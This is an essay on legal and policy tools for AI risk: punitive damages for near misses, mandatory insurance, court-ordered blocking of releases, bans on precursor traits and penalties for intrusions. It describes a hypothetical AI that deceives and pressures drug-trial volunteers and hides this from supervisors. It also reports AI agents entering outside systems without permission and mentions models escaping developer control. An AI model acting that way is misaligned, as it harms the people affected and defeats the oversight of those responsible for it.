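Some catastrophes would leave no court to sue in. Even if courts survived, a commenter on Weil's summary argued, a company able to kill millions of people would be so powerful that it might stop caring about national laws.

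### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that releasing the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation plus $20 million in punitive damages.

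In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for dividing the total among victims:

**Punitive damages = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)**

N is the expected harm from accidents too large for the developer to pay for. CP is the victim's own compensation, and CT is all the payable harm that the developer should have expected to cause. EP measures how closely the victim's type of injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all the payable harms.

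Without the last ratio, a developer might game the rule by removing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while leaving the catastrophic risk untouched. Under the formula, making small accidents rarer doesn't by itself lower the expected punitive damages. However, Weil acknowledges that a developer that eliminated payable accidents altogether would never face a punitive award.

The award also depends on how likely the small accident was. Weil's award of $2 billion gives the right incentive if the developer was almost certain to face such a case. If the chance was 10%, the developer would have expected to pay only $200 million. Using the expected harm for CT, as the formula's definition requires, corrects this by raising the award to $20 billion. But Weil also suggests that courts could use the harm the system has actually done, which would return the award to $2 billion.

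A developer with $10 billion in assets still can't pay the larger award of $20 billion. If the chance of a near miss were 1%, the award would have to be $200 billion, but the developer would again expect to pay no more than $100 million. Weil concedes that the scheme works badly if developers expect few warning accidents. It works best for dangers that often cause such accidents early on.

Current law presents further obstacles. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they dislike awards that are many times the compensation. In the drug trial the ratio is 200 to 1. There is also no precedent for basing an award on a disaster that didn't happen. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes. Weil also discusses sending part of the punitive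 damages to an AI safety fund instead of giving victims the whole sum.

Someone would still have to estimate the 0.2%. Weil suggests using capability evaluations to estimate, for each way a model could cause a disaster, whether the model is capable of it and how likely it would be to do it. Adding up the expected harm would give a lower limit, since evaluators may overlook some of the ways. So this version of liability depends on the same tests as a capability threshold and has the same weaknesses.

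Weil replies that every safety policy depends on an estimate of risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. Weil's own rules limit how much the jury can use that knowledge. Experts can use the failure to decide which dangers to examine, but the jury must use the probability that a reasonable developer would have estimated before release.

### Insurance before release

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover a model, or investors to put up enough money instead, couldn't release it. The release would then also depend on a more cautious decision-maker, which helps if a company's leaders underestimate the danger.

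If the developer in the earlier example had to buy $100 billion of insurance, a 1% risk would make the premium at least $1 billion. That is ten times what the developer would otherwise expect to pay, but still only a tenth of the expected harm. The developer would also pay at release rather than after an accident. Insurers have limited assets too, so insurance can narrow the gap between what a developer pays and the expected harm, but can't close it for the largest disasters.

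The requirement could also apply before training, based on the capabilities a developer anticipates. An insurer would then need a forecast, and planned training compute would be an obvious starting point, so a rule that targets harm directly would depend partly on compute as a proxy.

Weil and Arnold (2025) stress in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* that insurance complements clear liability but can't replace it. If courts would never hold a developer liable, its insurer would have no claims to pay and no reason to charge more for a dangerous model.

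Weil's article is a response to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who see liability as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. They worry that strict liability would discourage innovation that benefits everyone. Weil would subsidise those benefits directly, because letting developers ignore the harm they cause is a poorly targeted subsidy.

The three also suggest learning from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires American nuclear operators to buy insurance but caps their liability. Weil objects that a cap removes the incentive to prevent the largest accidents. He leaves open whether the Act suits nuclear power but thinks it is the wrong approach for frontier AI. He argues that regulators know how to make power stations safe, but that no rules short of a global ban on models above some level of capability would ensure that AI is safe.

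Weil's argument for liability is strong when a company can pay for the accidents it causes. For catastrophes, which are the main reason for compute thresholds, the argument depends on frequent near misses, several changes in the law and good estimates of very small probabilities. Shavell's conclusion that liability and regulation work best together fits the evidence better than making liability the centre of AI policy.

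### Blocking a model before it does damage

A government can also stop a release that it expects to cause damage. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a legal power to block or deter dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress that autumn includes a narrow version of this power.

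Stanciuc reports that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

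This test depends on the size of the possible damage, not on expected damage, which also accounts for probability. A 90% chance of $900 million in damage falls below the threshold, even though the expected damage is $810 million. For a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the government's power to act would depend on whether a judge considered a 1% risk "imminent".

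Critics mostly attacked the procedure. Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode AI pointed out that the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He also thinks the draft would probably make a court order harder to get than it is now.

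Mowshowitz argues that the power would take effect too late. He thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI accidents would be impossible to undo. He adds that the government already does this without a proper procedure, citing Anthropic's Fable 5 model. A formal power that companies could quickly challenge in court would be better for both sides.

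Timing matters most for models that people can download. A court can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies from thousands of private computers, so an order may have little effect if it comes only once damage is clearly imminent. Blocking a model by mistake for two weeks would reduce the developer's sales and inconvenience its customers, but this harm is much smaller than the disasters in the draft.

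Anthropic argues in its defence that the power to halt a model is substantial and that a government could abuse it. Anthony Cimino, who heads its federal affairs team, said the aim was for a court to act quickly in an emergency, as it can with urgent dangers in workplaces. He agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that the government can never use the power. He said the $1 billion and 50-person figures came from California law and that a company below them would still be liable for any damage.

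That last point is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay for damage that far exceeds its assets. California's figures also serve a different purpose, which is to help define a catastrophic risk that companies must plan for and sometimes report. That burdens them much less than a shutdown. A threshold for blocking models could reasonably be higher than one for planning and reporting, but it also has to allow action before the damage occurs.

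Anthropic promised to revise how the draft affects state laws. Cimino said the revision would make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a company can shut down its models. He offered only further discussion on blocking, though he thought it was probably time to reconsider the damage threshold. On 7 December, Amodei said he hadn't read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

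In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the frontier advances. Most of these measures would apply well before any damage was imminent.

### Banning traits that come before the harm

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, broadly meaning AI far more capable than people, and any system with certain "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in the magazine *Reason* that November, objected that the ban would cover systems people already use.

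A list of traits lets the government act long before a risk is imminent, and it doesn't depend on training compute. But a trait that a superintelligence would need may also be common in ordinary software. Suppose a list included the ability to find unknown security flaws. The list would cover a future system that could seize control of computer networks, but also a current system that a bank uses to test its defences.

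Anthropic's draft bill could therefore leave a dangerous model on the market until the government proves that disaster is close, while the proposed ban could remove many useful systems to prevent a system that doesn't exist yet. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). This would leave most current products alone, but legislators would have to distinguish recursive self-improvement from the help that AI already gives researchers.

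### Why nobody can meter a catastrophe

Even a carbon tax is triggered by emissions rather than by harm itself, since nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. The tax works because governments can calculate a car's CO2 emissions from its fuel use and multiply them by an estimate of the damage per tonne, which is about the same for every tonne. Weil contrasts this with AI, where nobody knows how much risk a given action by a developer adds, but people can often trace the damage to a particular system. He concludes that a tax suits emissions and liability suits AI.

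Past experience isn't enough to price the risk of rare disasters. Suppose that developers release 300 similar models and none causes a catastrophe. If the true risk were 1% per model, the chance of this happening would still be about 5%. If the risk were 0.01%, the chance would be 97%. For a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the right charge per model would be $10 billion at the higher risk and $100 million at the lower one, and 300 releases without a catastrophe are too few to rule out either with much confidence. The next generation of models would also differ from these 300, so the record would be a poor guide to their risk.

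A carbon tax can be charged per litre of fuel because burning a litre releases a predictable amount of carbon dioxide. Training compute is as easy to count as fuel, but the harm per FLOP varies, so a tax per FLOP would work more like a tax on owning a car, which is the same however much the car pollutes.

### Harms that the law can charge for now

Smaller AI harms happen often enough for courts and regulators to deal with them directly. How well this works depends on how fully each harm meets Shavell's conditions.

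| Harm | Can a court measure it? | Can the victim find who caused it? | Can they pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud using AI | Yes, as money lost | Often not, if the criminal hides | The criminal often can't; a large developer can |
| Defamation by a chatbot | Partly, since reputation has no price | Yes, if someone saved the answer | Usually, if the developer is large |
| Intrusion by an AI agent | Mostly, as repair costs and exposed data | Sometimes only if the developer discloses it | Usually, if the developer is large |
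| Election disinformation | Hardly | Rarely | Depends on who spread it |
| Global catastrophe | Perhaps, if courts still function | Perhaps | No |

Losses from fraud are easy to measure, but responsibility for them is hard to assign. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write a convincing letter, a court has to decide how much of the loss the developer should bear, given that the criminal might have written a similar letter anyway. Penalizing the criminal is the most direct rule. Holding the developer liable makes more sense if its product made the fraud much easier and it ignored cheap precautions.

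With defamation, the false statement is the harm, so the size of the model is irrelevant. A small chatbot that falsely accuses a named person of a crime can do as much damage as a large one. It is difficult to decide who is responsible when a machine composed the words, but legislators could settle that without measuring the model's capability.

Liability does not cover some serious harms. Weil's examples include election interference and damage caused by competitors' reactions. If Meta released a model whose methods helped Chinese laboratories catch up, and OpenAI rushed out an unsafe product in response, no court would hold Meta liable. Safety rules would have to cover such cases.

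Intrusions are the best candidate for a direct rule. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists several that OpenAI has admitted besides the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broke into a non-public Medicare portal run by the Australian government. Each case has an identifiable victim and a developer that can pay. A legislature could set a penalty for every outside system that a company's agents enter without permission, regardless of whether anyone is injured or how much compute went into the model.

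Such a penalty would give companies a reason to hide intrusions, since victims may never learn whose agents were responsible. Hiding an intrusion would therefore have to cost a company more, on average, than reporting it. If the authorities discovered one in four hidden intrusions, the penalty for hiding one would have to be more than four times the penalty for reporting it.
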